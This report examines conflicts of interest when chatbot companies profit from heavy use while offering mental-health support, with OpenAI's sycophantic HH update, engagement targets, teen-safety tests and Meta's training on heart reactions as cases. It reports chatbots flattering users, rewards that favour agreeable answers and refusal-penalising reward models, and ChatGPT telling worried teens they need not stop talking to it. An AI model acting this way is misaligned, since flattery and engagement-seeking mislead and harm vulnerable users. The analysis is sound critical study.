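# Conflicts of interest when AI companies both profit from compulsive use and offer treatment

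## What the conflict of interest is and how AI companies earn from heavy use

People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for help with personal troubles as well as work. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support, according to surveys that JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, collected in *AI Chatbots* (2026). Some users find they cannot cut back. Chatbot companies often gain when people use their products more. Many also offer wellbeing support, meaning any help with distress or overuse, from break reminders and crisis referrals to coaching. Most say they do not provide treatment, which is care for a diagnosed or suspected disorder. A company that profits from heavy use and also advises heavy users has a conflict of interest, and how strong it is depends largely on the company's pricing.

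### Primary and secondary interests

The concept of a conflict of interest comes from the law on fiduciaries, people who have undertaken to act for someone else and therefore owe that person loyalty and care. Medicine's standard definition dates from a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as a "set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is what the professional role exists to protect, such as a patient's welfare. Secondary interests include money, career advancement and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision.

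For a chatbot company, the primary interest is the health of a user who turns to it for help, and the secondary interest is the revenue or growth that the user's activity brings. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because doctors agree to put their patients' welfare first, while a software company ordinarily owes its customers a working product and honest dealing. But the comparison seems fair once a company offers to help someone who is distressed or overuses its product, because it is then asking that person to trust its judgment about what is good for them.

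By this definition, a conflict of interest can exist even if nobody has behaved badly and the secondary interest never changes a decision. An executive who replies that revenue plays no part in safety decisions may be telling the truth, but the conflict still exists. The Institute of Medicine's committee left motives out of the definition because outsiders can rarely establish them, especially inside institutions, where many small judgments feed into each decision, and because a serious attempt to establish them would be slow and intrusive. The committee also cited research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, and that people may not notice the influence.

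The National Academies chapter also explains why critics often cannot judge a company by its results instead, as the company might ask them to. The people a decision affects often cannot assess it, and experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. The problem is worse with chatbots because the companies hold the usage records. JCOTS found a lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting for commercial chatbots.

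The committee distinguished a conflict of interest from a conflict of obligation, in which two equally valid duties call for different actions. A company faces a conflict of obligation when an adult wants to keep talking to its chatbot late into the night. It can fairly cite respect for that person's choices as a reason not to interrupt, and concern for their health as a reason to do so. If the company also earns money from the extra hours, it has a conflict of interest as well, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it acted on its duties or for the money.

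### Compulsive use and the dispute over addiction

Compulsive use is use that harms a person and that they have tried and failed to cut back. Heavy use is not necessarily compulsive, since a programmer may send a chatbot hundreds of messages a day and be happy to. A student who sends forty a day, and has quit three times and gone back, may be using it compulsively.

Researchers disagree about the separate question of whether compulsive chatbot use can amount to an addiction. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals lists a chatbot disorder, as Vasiliu (2026) points out in the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*. Both manuals recognise gambling disorder, but only the World Health Organization's ICD-11 recognises gaming disorder. The American manual, DSM-5-TR, lists internet gaming disorder as a condition for further study. Vasiliu proposes a scale of severity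 for chatbot use that runs from problematic use through dependence to addiction, which would involve loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite the consequences. The order is awkward because dependence need not involve any clear impairment, yet it ranks above problematic use, which involves impairment or distress.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (2025), by the psychologists Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, argues that calling a behaviour addictive requires convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, distress and impaired functioning, and that studies of chatbot use had not supplied it. Researchers had already built at least four scales of "ChatGPT addiction", all modelled on substance use disorders, and the three psychologists saw this as a familiar panic about new technology. They warned of unnecessary treatment and excessive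 regulation.

In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), Shen, Huang and colleagues analysed 334 entries about addictive chatbot use from 14 forums on the discussion site Reddit. Users described symptoms that match established components of behavioural addiction, including relapse and conflict with the rest of life. The researchers sorted the cases into three types: escapist roleplay, attachment to a simulated companion, and "epistemic rabbit holes", in which users are drawn in by information. They argue that in all three, users get exactly what they want with almost no effort. Dongwook Yoon, the paper's senior author, goes further in a University of British Columbia news item, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), saying that deliberate design decisions by some companies contribute to the problem.

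The study partly answers the sceptics' objection by documenting people who report real damage and failed attempts to stop. But the researchers looked for people who wrote about addiction, so their sample cannot show how common such cases are. Self-reports also cannot show that the chatbot caused the damage.

Surveys do not settle the matter either. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents in which 17% met the researchers' criteria for AI dependence at first and 24% a semester later. In a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe, 33% showed "addictive patterns", yet 66% reported failed attempts to reduce their use, so the measured rate depends heavily on the criterion chosen. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that researchers often used the terms dependence, addiction and overreliance interchangeably. Most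 of the studies surveyed people only once. They link compulsive use to depression and loneliness, but cannot show whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it.

Some clinicians are already treating patients who use chatbots as if they had an addiction, according to *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026). It summarises a New York Times report for which more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experience. Treuer and Incze argue in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) that the addiction framework is useful for intensive chatbot use, particularly when a patient is also vulnerable to psychosis. Theirs is a viewpoint article and does not test the framework.

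The conflict of interest exists however this dispute ends, because a company can earn money from people who try and fail to stop whether or not psychiatrists name their condition. But companies still have a stake in the dispute. A company has reason to favour a narrow definition of addiction if it faces blame for its product, and a broad one if it sells help, since a broad definition means more people need what it sells.

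Chatbots in helpful roles may also be prone to overuse. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extracted 8,207 accounts of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 Reddit posts and grouped them by the role the chatbot played. Romantic partners were most often associated with mood regulation and strong attachment. Disruption of offline life was more frequent with "coach" companions (25%) and "guardian" companions (19%), the roles that look most like support. The researchers inferred all these signs from what people wrote, without any diagnosis, and people who seek out a coach may already have disrupted lives.

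### Peer groups without company ties

Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA) offers help without this conflict of interest. It began about nine years ago as an online fellowship modeled on Alcoholics Anonymous, mainly for people hooked on games, streaming or social media. Coleman (2026) reported in *Rise of the 12-step program for AI addiction* that chatbot users were joining too by December 2026. Volunteers run ITAA, its members fund it, and meetings are free. It declares no affiliation with outside interests.

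In *Recovering from AI Addiction*, Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous offers ten questions for people who wonder whether they have a problem. These include whether they swear off AI or set limits and then break them, which is close to the definition of compulsive use above, and whether they hide how much time they spend. Members attend meetings, call one another and work through the twelve steps with a more experienced member as sponsor. They also decide for themselves what sobriety means. Some give up chatbots altogether, and others use them only for work. A company that depends on use would lose revenue by recommending that people give up chatbots altogether.

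ITAA is independent, but it describes AI addiction as an established condition that changes the brain much as drugs do, which is a stronger claim than Vasiliu's review supports. The evidence ITAA cites for its method comes from Alcoholics Anonymous and concerns alcohol. ITAA encourages members to use professional care alongside the fellowship.

A second kind of group serves people who struggled with delusion more than habit. The Human Line Project, a nonprofit, runs support groups, and Coleman writes that many of those involved have experienced AI-induced delusional thinking themselves. These people have also found each other through the press. Allan Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that his experience with a chatbot had left him with suicidal thoughts, though he had no history of mental illness. After he went public, another man read his story in the New York Times and recognised his own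 experience in it.

### How pricing changes the incentive

Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, for example in messages sent or time spent. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. Chatbots differ from older online services in that each reply takes a noticeable amount of computing, which costs the company money, so some chatbot companies may not want more of both.

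In a hypothetical example, a company has 1,000 users, of whom 950 send 10 messages a day and 50 send 300. Each message costs the company 0.3 cents, so over a 30-day month a light user costs it $0.90 and a heavy user $27. The company could charge everyone a flat $20 a month, or charge nothing and earn 0.5 cents a message from advertising.

| Monthly profit | Flat fee of $20 | Advertising, no fee |
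|---|---|---|
| From each light user | $19.10 | $0.60 |
| From each heavy user | –$7.00 | $18.00 |
| From all 1,000 users | $17,795 | $1,470 |
| From all 1,000, if heavy users halve their use | $18,470 | $1,020 |

Under the flat fee, the company loses $7 on every heavy user. If a break reminder persuades one of them to halve their use, the company saves $13.50 a month, so the change helps both its finances and the user's health. With advertising, the 50 heavy users bring in $900 of the $1,470 profit, or 61%. If the reminder persuaded all of them to halve their use, total profit would fall by 31%. AI companies commonly charge software developers by volume, which creates the same kind of incentive as advertising.

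Not all 50 heavy users are compulsive, so the example gives an upper limit on what the company earns from compulsion. It also leaves out several indirect gains from heavy use, which can reverse a subscription company's incentive.

Upgrades are the easiest to calculate. Suppose some heavy users reach a limit and move to a $40 plan, each turning a $7 loss into a $13 profit. If they later halved their use and returned to the $20 plan, the company would make only $6.50 from each. On these figures, once more than about two-thirds of heavy users have upgraded, the company earns less if the whole group cuts down. Cheaper computing also gives the subscription company less reason to encourage moderation. At 0.1 cents a message, halving a heavy user's activity saves $4.50 a month instead of $13.50, and a modest indirect gain from heavy use could outweigh that saving.

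Conversations also give the company data. In the example, the 50 heavy users write 450,000 of the 735,000 messages each month, and the company can use these messages to improve its models or tailor replies to each person. JCOTS lists tailoring based on a detailed long-term memory of the user among the design features that may raise the risk of emotional manipulation.

A company's incentives also depend on which usage figures it shows investors. If the heavy users sent half as many messages but still opened the app every day, the number of daily active users would not change, while total messages would fall by 31%. A company that advertises its daily user count therefore has reason to bring people back each day but little reason to keep them talking for hours, while one that advertises time spent or messages sent has reason to do both.

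A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compared free chatbots to a drug dealer's free samples, with companies profiting later from advertising, data sales and licensing to businesses. The comparison suits free products funded by advertising, but it fits flat-rate subscriptions poorly because the subscriber has already paid and each further use costs the company money.

### Seven companies compared

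Most of the largest chatbot companies and the best-known makers of companion apps, which are chatbots built for friendship, romance or emotional closeness, combine these sources of income in different ways.

| Company and chatbot | Main income connected with the chatbot | Direct effect of one more message |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Subscriptions, advertising, fees from developers | A cost on a flat plan without advertisements, possible revenue elsewhere |
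| Google (Gemini) | Subscriptions, within a company that lives mainly on advertising | A cost on a flat plan, with possible gains in Google's other products |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Mainly advertising across its apps | Possible revenue, if it keeps people in the apps or improves targeting |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Subscriptions, fees from businesses and developers | A cost on a flat plan, revenue where customers pay by volume |
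| xAI (Grok) | Subscriptions, alongside advertising on the social network X | A cost on a flat plan, with possible gains on X |
| Character.AI | Subscriptions and advertising | A cost for subscribers, possible revenue from users who see advertisements |
| Luka (Replika) | Mainly subscriptions | A cost, which pays off through renewals and upgrades |

Based on pricing alone, Meta has the clearest reason to want long conversations and Luka has one of the weakest. But a subscription company still needs people to renew, and a user who feels attached to a chatbot is less likely to cancel. Character.AI's account-deletion screen in 2025, quoted by Shen and colleagues, warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared", which made leaving harder but didn't increase use.

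JCOTS concluded that companies may put engagement ahead of safety when their potential revenue depends on engagement. It named features that could prioritize engagement over safety, such as replies that end with a follow-up question or a teaser, and chatbots that express sadness when a user says goodbye. However, it found little research showing that particular features cause harm across the population, and it noted that features can cause harm that their designers did not intend. Follow-up questions, for instance, also help people learn to use a chatbot well.

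The companies' accounts of how they train their models are ambiguous in the same way. According to the commission, OpenAI reportedly trains its models to be empathetic and engaging. Anthropic describes cultivating a "warm relationship" between Claude and its users, while wanting them not to see that relationship as "more than it is". A warm manner can comfort someone in distress, and it can also bring them back the next day. A 2025 report by the UK's AI Security Institute, which JCOTS cites, found that most people who used AI for emotional support used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and only 5% used a chatbot marketed for companionship, so this is not mainly an issue for companion apps.

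## How OpenAI pursued growth and mental health support in ChatGPT

ChatGPT is the most popular chatbot in the world, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users. Since 2025, OpenAI has added many features for users in distress while also giving its staff growth targets. The two aims first conflicted openly over an April 2025 update to ChatGPT.

### The HH update

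Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told them the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used the chatbot. Some colleagues did not see why that mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

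That month Turley oversaw an update to GPT-4o, the model that ChatGPT used by default. Engineers built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions of a product. Users preferred the answers from a version known inside the company as HH and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

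Before release, OpenAI staff talked to HH to judge how it behaved, a step the company calls a vibe check. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on Friday 25 April, and users immediately complained about the flattery. When one user mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw HH.

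OpenAI gave its own explanation a week after the release, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers on several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users, and making high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to rate agreeable answers well, so the new signal probably favoured flattery. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

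OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its competitor Anthropic had built one in 2022. OpenAI acknowledged that some of its expert testers had found the model slightly off. It weighed their impressions against good A/B test results, went with the test results, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI also wrote that users who tried HH liked it, but did not mention that they came back more often.

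To judge the conflict of interest, it matters why OpenAI released HH. The company may have released it because users liked it, which would mean it misread genuine evidence about quality. If the rate of daily return contributed to the decision, a growth measure outweighed a judgment about what was good for users. The employees' account favours this second explanation, but it doesn't show how much the return rate counted in the managers' decision.

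The withdrawal was also less complete than it looked. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, and told users its responses were more balanced. But Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

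The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. A collection of cases like this cannot show how many would have had a crisis anyway, or which version of the model they were using.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block its release, even when A/B tests look good. It also wrote that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and that this had not been a primary focus.

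### Two studies of heavy users

A month before HH, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had reported that the people who used ChatGPT most also tended to fare worst. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed users of the chatbot's voice mode. They received 1,743 responses from "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day, and 2,333 from a random sample of voice users. The two groups gave similar answers. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority in either group did. Because people chose whether to respond, the sample may not be typical.

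The researchers also ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional signs such as affectionate language or requests for support. Most power users rarely or never showed these signs. An average across all users would therefore hide the top tenth, who showed them regularly, including a few people who showed them in more than half of their conversations.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that accompanied the survey. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice with personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. They then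 compared people's final scores with the time they had spent using ChatGPT, adjusting for age, gender and starting scores.

| Outcome and scale | Coefficient for daily time spent |
|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people (0 to 5) | –0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) | +0.10 |
| Problematic use of the chatbot (1 to 5) | +0.04 |

A positive coefficient means that, after the adjustments, people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended with higher scores. All four results were statistically significant, but the shifts were modest for most participants, who averaged 5.3 minutes a day. Even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

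The main limitation is that participants chose how long to talk. Adjusting for starting scores helps, but someone whose month went badly may have turned to ChatGPT more as a result. Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but because the trial had no group that went without a chatbot, the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

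The trial gives randomised evidence on whether design can increase use. People with the engaging voice spent 6.16 minutes a day with ChatGPT, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. After the researchers adjusted for time spent, both voice groups ended up less dependent on the chatbot than the text group. But that adjustment removes the effect of the extra time the voices caused, so it may understate the harm from a more engaging design.

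OpenAI already had these studies when it released HH. They did not prove that heavy use harms people, but they gave the company reason to examine carefully any change that made people use ChatGPT more.

### GPT-5 and the Code Orange memo

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI improve the responses further in an October update, for example by writing model answers and rating the chatbot's replies.

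OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported the results and estimated how many users showed signs of distress. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the estimates into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Sign in the user's messages | Share of weekly users | People | Acceptable answers on OpenAI's hard test, August and October versions | Fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
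|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27%, then 92% | 39% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77%, then 91% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50%, then 97% | 42% |

If the same shares held among 1.2 billion users, the numbers would be 840,000, 1.8 million and 1.8 million. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change. The third row covers attachment that may come at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is not the same as compulsive use. It would probably miss many of the people whom Shen and colleagues found in "epistemic rabbit holes".

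OpenAI defined what counts as a good answer and built the tests, and the clinicians who rated answers for it agreed only 71 to 77% of the time. But outsiders also found an improvement. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist whose Stanford lab compared the two models, told the Times that GPT-5 was better at recognizing mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition. It still could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation.

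The MIT lab also found that GPT-5 did much better in simulated crises, but the model still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. This exception bears on the conflict of interest, though revenue may not be the reason for it. Clinicians have long-established guidance on psychosis and suicide that OpenAI could train a model to follow, but hardly any on overuse of chatbots.

Other companies' chatbots had similar weaknesses. In November 2025, Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with Vasan's lab and judged all four unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health. Later models have not improved on every measure. OpenAI's *GPT-Live* reports that, in difficult cases from real use, a new voice model scored 0.82 on emotional reliance, down from 0.88 for the older one, and 0.96 on self-harm, up from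 0.89.

Some users found GPT-5 colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four people who saw it, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Around the same time OpenAI let users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly" or "quirky".

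OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, told the Times that the company wants to help users thrive, and that it tracks whether they return because this shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". OpenAI's definitions of emotional reliance give the phrase "healthy engagement" some meaning by distinguishing healthy use from attachment that crowds out the rest of life. But the target in the memo, as employees described it, counted all daily users equally, whether they were glad to be back or had tried to quit and failed.

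The release of GPT-5 is still good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes accept a less popular product for the sake of safety, but Code Orange suggests that there was a limit to how much popularity the company would give up.

### Break reminders and other support

OpenAI's support features mostly do not reduce the number of daily users. ChatGPT now suggests a break during long sessions, which may shorten a visit without keeping the user from returning the next day. It also directs users to crisis hotlines and passes some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced that adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact, whom the company would notify if the user seemed to need support. The same update reported that a California court had combined several mental health lawsuits over ChatGPT into one proceeding.

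OpenAI has also developed safety summaries, which help ChatGPT recognise risks that build up over time. In the company's internal tests of everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries, so they don't seem to have made ChatGPT less popular. Human review appears more limited. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who cannot keep up with the disturbing messages.

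A model can also encourage someone to see other people while keeping them in the chat. In one sample conversation that OpenAI published in October 2025, ChatGPT answers a user who prefers talking to AI. It replies that it is there to add to the good things people give, "not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others. It then asks what makes talking to it feel easier, a question a therapist might well ask too, but in a session that ends after an hour.

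### The Expert Council and erotic chat

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced an advisory group of outside specialists in fields such as psychology, psychiatry and child development. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members' role as advising the company, asking it questions and helping to define healthy use. OpenAI said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council has no veto.

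Hours later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotic conversations for adults, which would lift a ban on adult content that dated from OpenAI's break with the companion app Replika. *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that Altman defended the plan after critics attacked it. Respect for adults' choices is a legitimate reason to allow erotica. But Altman also suggested that it would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. OpenAI therefore faced a conflict of interest as well as a real question about its duties.

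OpenAI had told the New York Times that it would ask the council how erotica might affect users' wellbeing. But by the time it briefed the members in January 2026, it had already told them that it intended to go ahead. The members unanimously opposed the plan, arguing that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get around the age checks. One member warned that OpenAI could create a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT.

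The worry about minors was well founded. OpenAI's age detection had at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With about 100 million minors using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have given about 12 million of them access to the erotic mode.

The vote did not stop the plan, but in early March OpenAI postponed the launch, saying it wanted to focus on other products and also citing internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month it put the project on hold indefinitely, after employees and investors had objected too. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* and The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) both drew on Financial Times reporting. In September, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica,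 reported that the plan still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained.

It is hard to say how much the council achieved, because by the time OpenAI gave up the plan, investors and employees also opposed it and the age check was faulty. The council's unanimous vote may have strengthened the employees' case, particularly after the press reported it. A plan that worked technically and pleased investors would have been a harder test of the council's influence, and the council had no formal power to stop one.

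### Health in ChatGPT and the APA

OpenAI at first kept its health product apart from ordinary chats. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) described a separate space where users could connect medical records and wellness apps. The space had its own memory, and nothing from it would flow into other conversations. OpenAI said it would not train its main models on conversations there. The company stressed that Health was not for diagnosis or treatment.

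OpenAI released Health in ChatGPT to American adults on 23 July, having moved it into the main chat. A member of the product team told reporters that more than 70% of early testers had kept discussing their health there anyway, because people find it hard to separate health from the rest of life. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that OpenAI still does not use connected medical records, Apple Health data or conversations that draw on them to train its main models or target advertisements, whatever training setting the user has chosen. OpenAI also gives the connected information extra encryption, and ChatGPT asks permission by default before using it.

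Conversations that don't use connected data follow the user's ordinary settings, which allow training unless the user opts out. The protection therefore depends more on where information came from than on how sensitive it is. A user who connects a cholesterol result gets more protection than one who types out an account of a breakdown. Typing out sensitive information like this is probably common, since more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week.

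Some users also treat ChatGPT's answers as care, whatever OpenAI intends. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced a collaboration with the American Psychological Association, which is separate from the American Psychiatric Association, the publisher of the diagnostic manual DSM-5-TR. OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) lists planned guidance for parents, and resources to help clinicians and school psychologists recognise overreliance on AI and intervene in unhealthy use.

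Clinicians need such guidance, and the association has expertise that OpenAI lacks. But OpenAI also gains a say in how professionals recognise overuse of its own product, and it has a financial stake in what they decide. OpenAI did not disclose in its announcement who pays for the work or who approves the final text.

### Advertising around sensitive conversations

OpenAI shows advertisements to users of its Free and low-cost Go plans, and in August 2026 it extended them to 31 European markets. *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not show them in sensitive or regulated conversations or to accounts of under-18s. A separate system picks the advertisements, and advertisers cannot influence ChatGPT's answers. A conversation about depression or suicide should count as sensitive. If it does, OpenAI earns no advertising money directly from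 that conversation, which removes the most obvious form of the conflict of interest.

The exclusion works only if OpenAI's systems recognise the conversation as sensitive, and people often reveal distress indirectly. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had changed its advertising rules four times since March and had begun to accept some health advertisements.

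The rule is also weak because it applies to individual conversations, while compulsive use is a habit that spans many of them. A lonely user who opens ChatGPT every night should see no advertisements while talking about being lonely, but may see some when they go on to ask about headphones. What they said about loneliness need not affect which advertisements they see, though. Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, reported that OpenAI chose advertisements by the topic of the current conversation and did not use past chats or memories.

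### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections that it switches on for users it knows or suspects are aged 13 to 17. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that the chatbot would not use romantic language with these users or imply that it had feelings. OpenAI also promised break reminders and wider alerts to parents.

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested these promises. The nonprofit had tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August, and it repeated the same prompts after the launch, for a total of more than 4,000. It rated the product an unacceptable risk for under-18s.

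Clinical reviewers judged many of ChatGPT's crisis answers sound, and it reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay. It was worse at directing teenagers to professional help. On 201 prompts that psychiatrists had identified as calling for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor, ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before the launch and 23% after it. The share that included any such resource fell from 77% to 74%, while the share that suggested involving a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

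Parental alerts were also unreliable. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents and wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer.

Testers saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions with almost 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders seem to depend on the length of a single conversation, so a teenager who keeps opening new chats could go all day without seeing one.

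ChatGPT also handled attachment to itself differently from other risks. It reliably suggested talking to a trusted adult when testers described danger from another person, such as a stranger online, but rarely did so when they described a crush on ChatGPT or friends who worried that they talked to it too much. It answered the remark about worried friends with "You don't have to stop talking to me" both before and after the launch.

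This pattern could come from a conflict of interest or from training on many examples of dangerous people and few of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. Outside tests cannot distinguish between these causes, but the effect on a teenager who wants to cut down on chatbot use is the same.

Engagement features can be hard to remove safely. After the launch, the share of ChatGPT's answers to the crisis prompts that ended with a question fell from 28% to 2%. Many of the earlier questions had been safety checks, such as whether the user felt faint. ChatGPT still offered to continue the chat, however. When a tester described signs of psychosis, it ended its answer by inviting the tester to keep talking about them.

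The comparison of the two rounds has limits because OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between them, and Common Sense Media did not measure how well its raters agreed. Common Sense Media's findings about the product after the launch don't depend on that comparison. Robbie Torney, who runs its AI programmes, told Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that the new version did not behave very differently from the old one and that parents would have no way of noticing.

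Teenagers' accounts showed no advertisements, as OpenAI had promised, but ChatGPT often recommended products with prices and links. OpenAI also still collected other commercially useful information. When a tester described hearing voices after four days without sleep, ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with a prompt to choose the better of two responses. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it displayed a request for an App Store rating.

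## Experiments that trained chatbots on user approval and retention

When ChatGPT asks someone in distress to choose the better of two answers, a company can use that choice as training data. Training on user feedback adjusts a model to produce more of the answers that people rate highly or that keep them in the conversation. This can make a chatbot act in a company's commercial interest even if no employee decides to exploit anyone. Two companies have published results from training or steering chatbots this way with real customers, and academic researchers have used simulated users to test how harmful the resulting behaviour can be.

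### How a reaction becomes a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta researchers trained a chatbot on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users can attach to Meta AI's messages.

The researchers could have logged thumbs-up ratings, whether the user kept talking, or whether the user came back the next day. They chose hearts, partly because hearts correlated with retention. When the heart ratio on a new user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The company's interest in retention therefore influenced the choice of data before any training began.

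The researchers then built a reward model, a program that scores answers. Users put a heart on only about one message in 1,000, so the researchers assembled a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and trained a small language model to estimate how likely an answer was to receive a heart. The model could then score answers that no user had seen.

In the last step, the chatbot wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. Meta also rewarded helpfulness and safety, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. It tried two weights for hearts and tested the resulting chatbots on real users.

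| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from real users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | –4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | –16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and heart reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Safety scores fell somewhat. Users rarely gave hearts to refusals, so the reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals.

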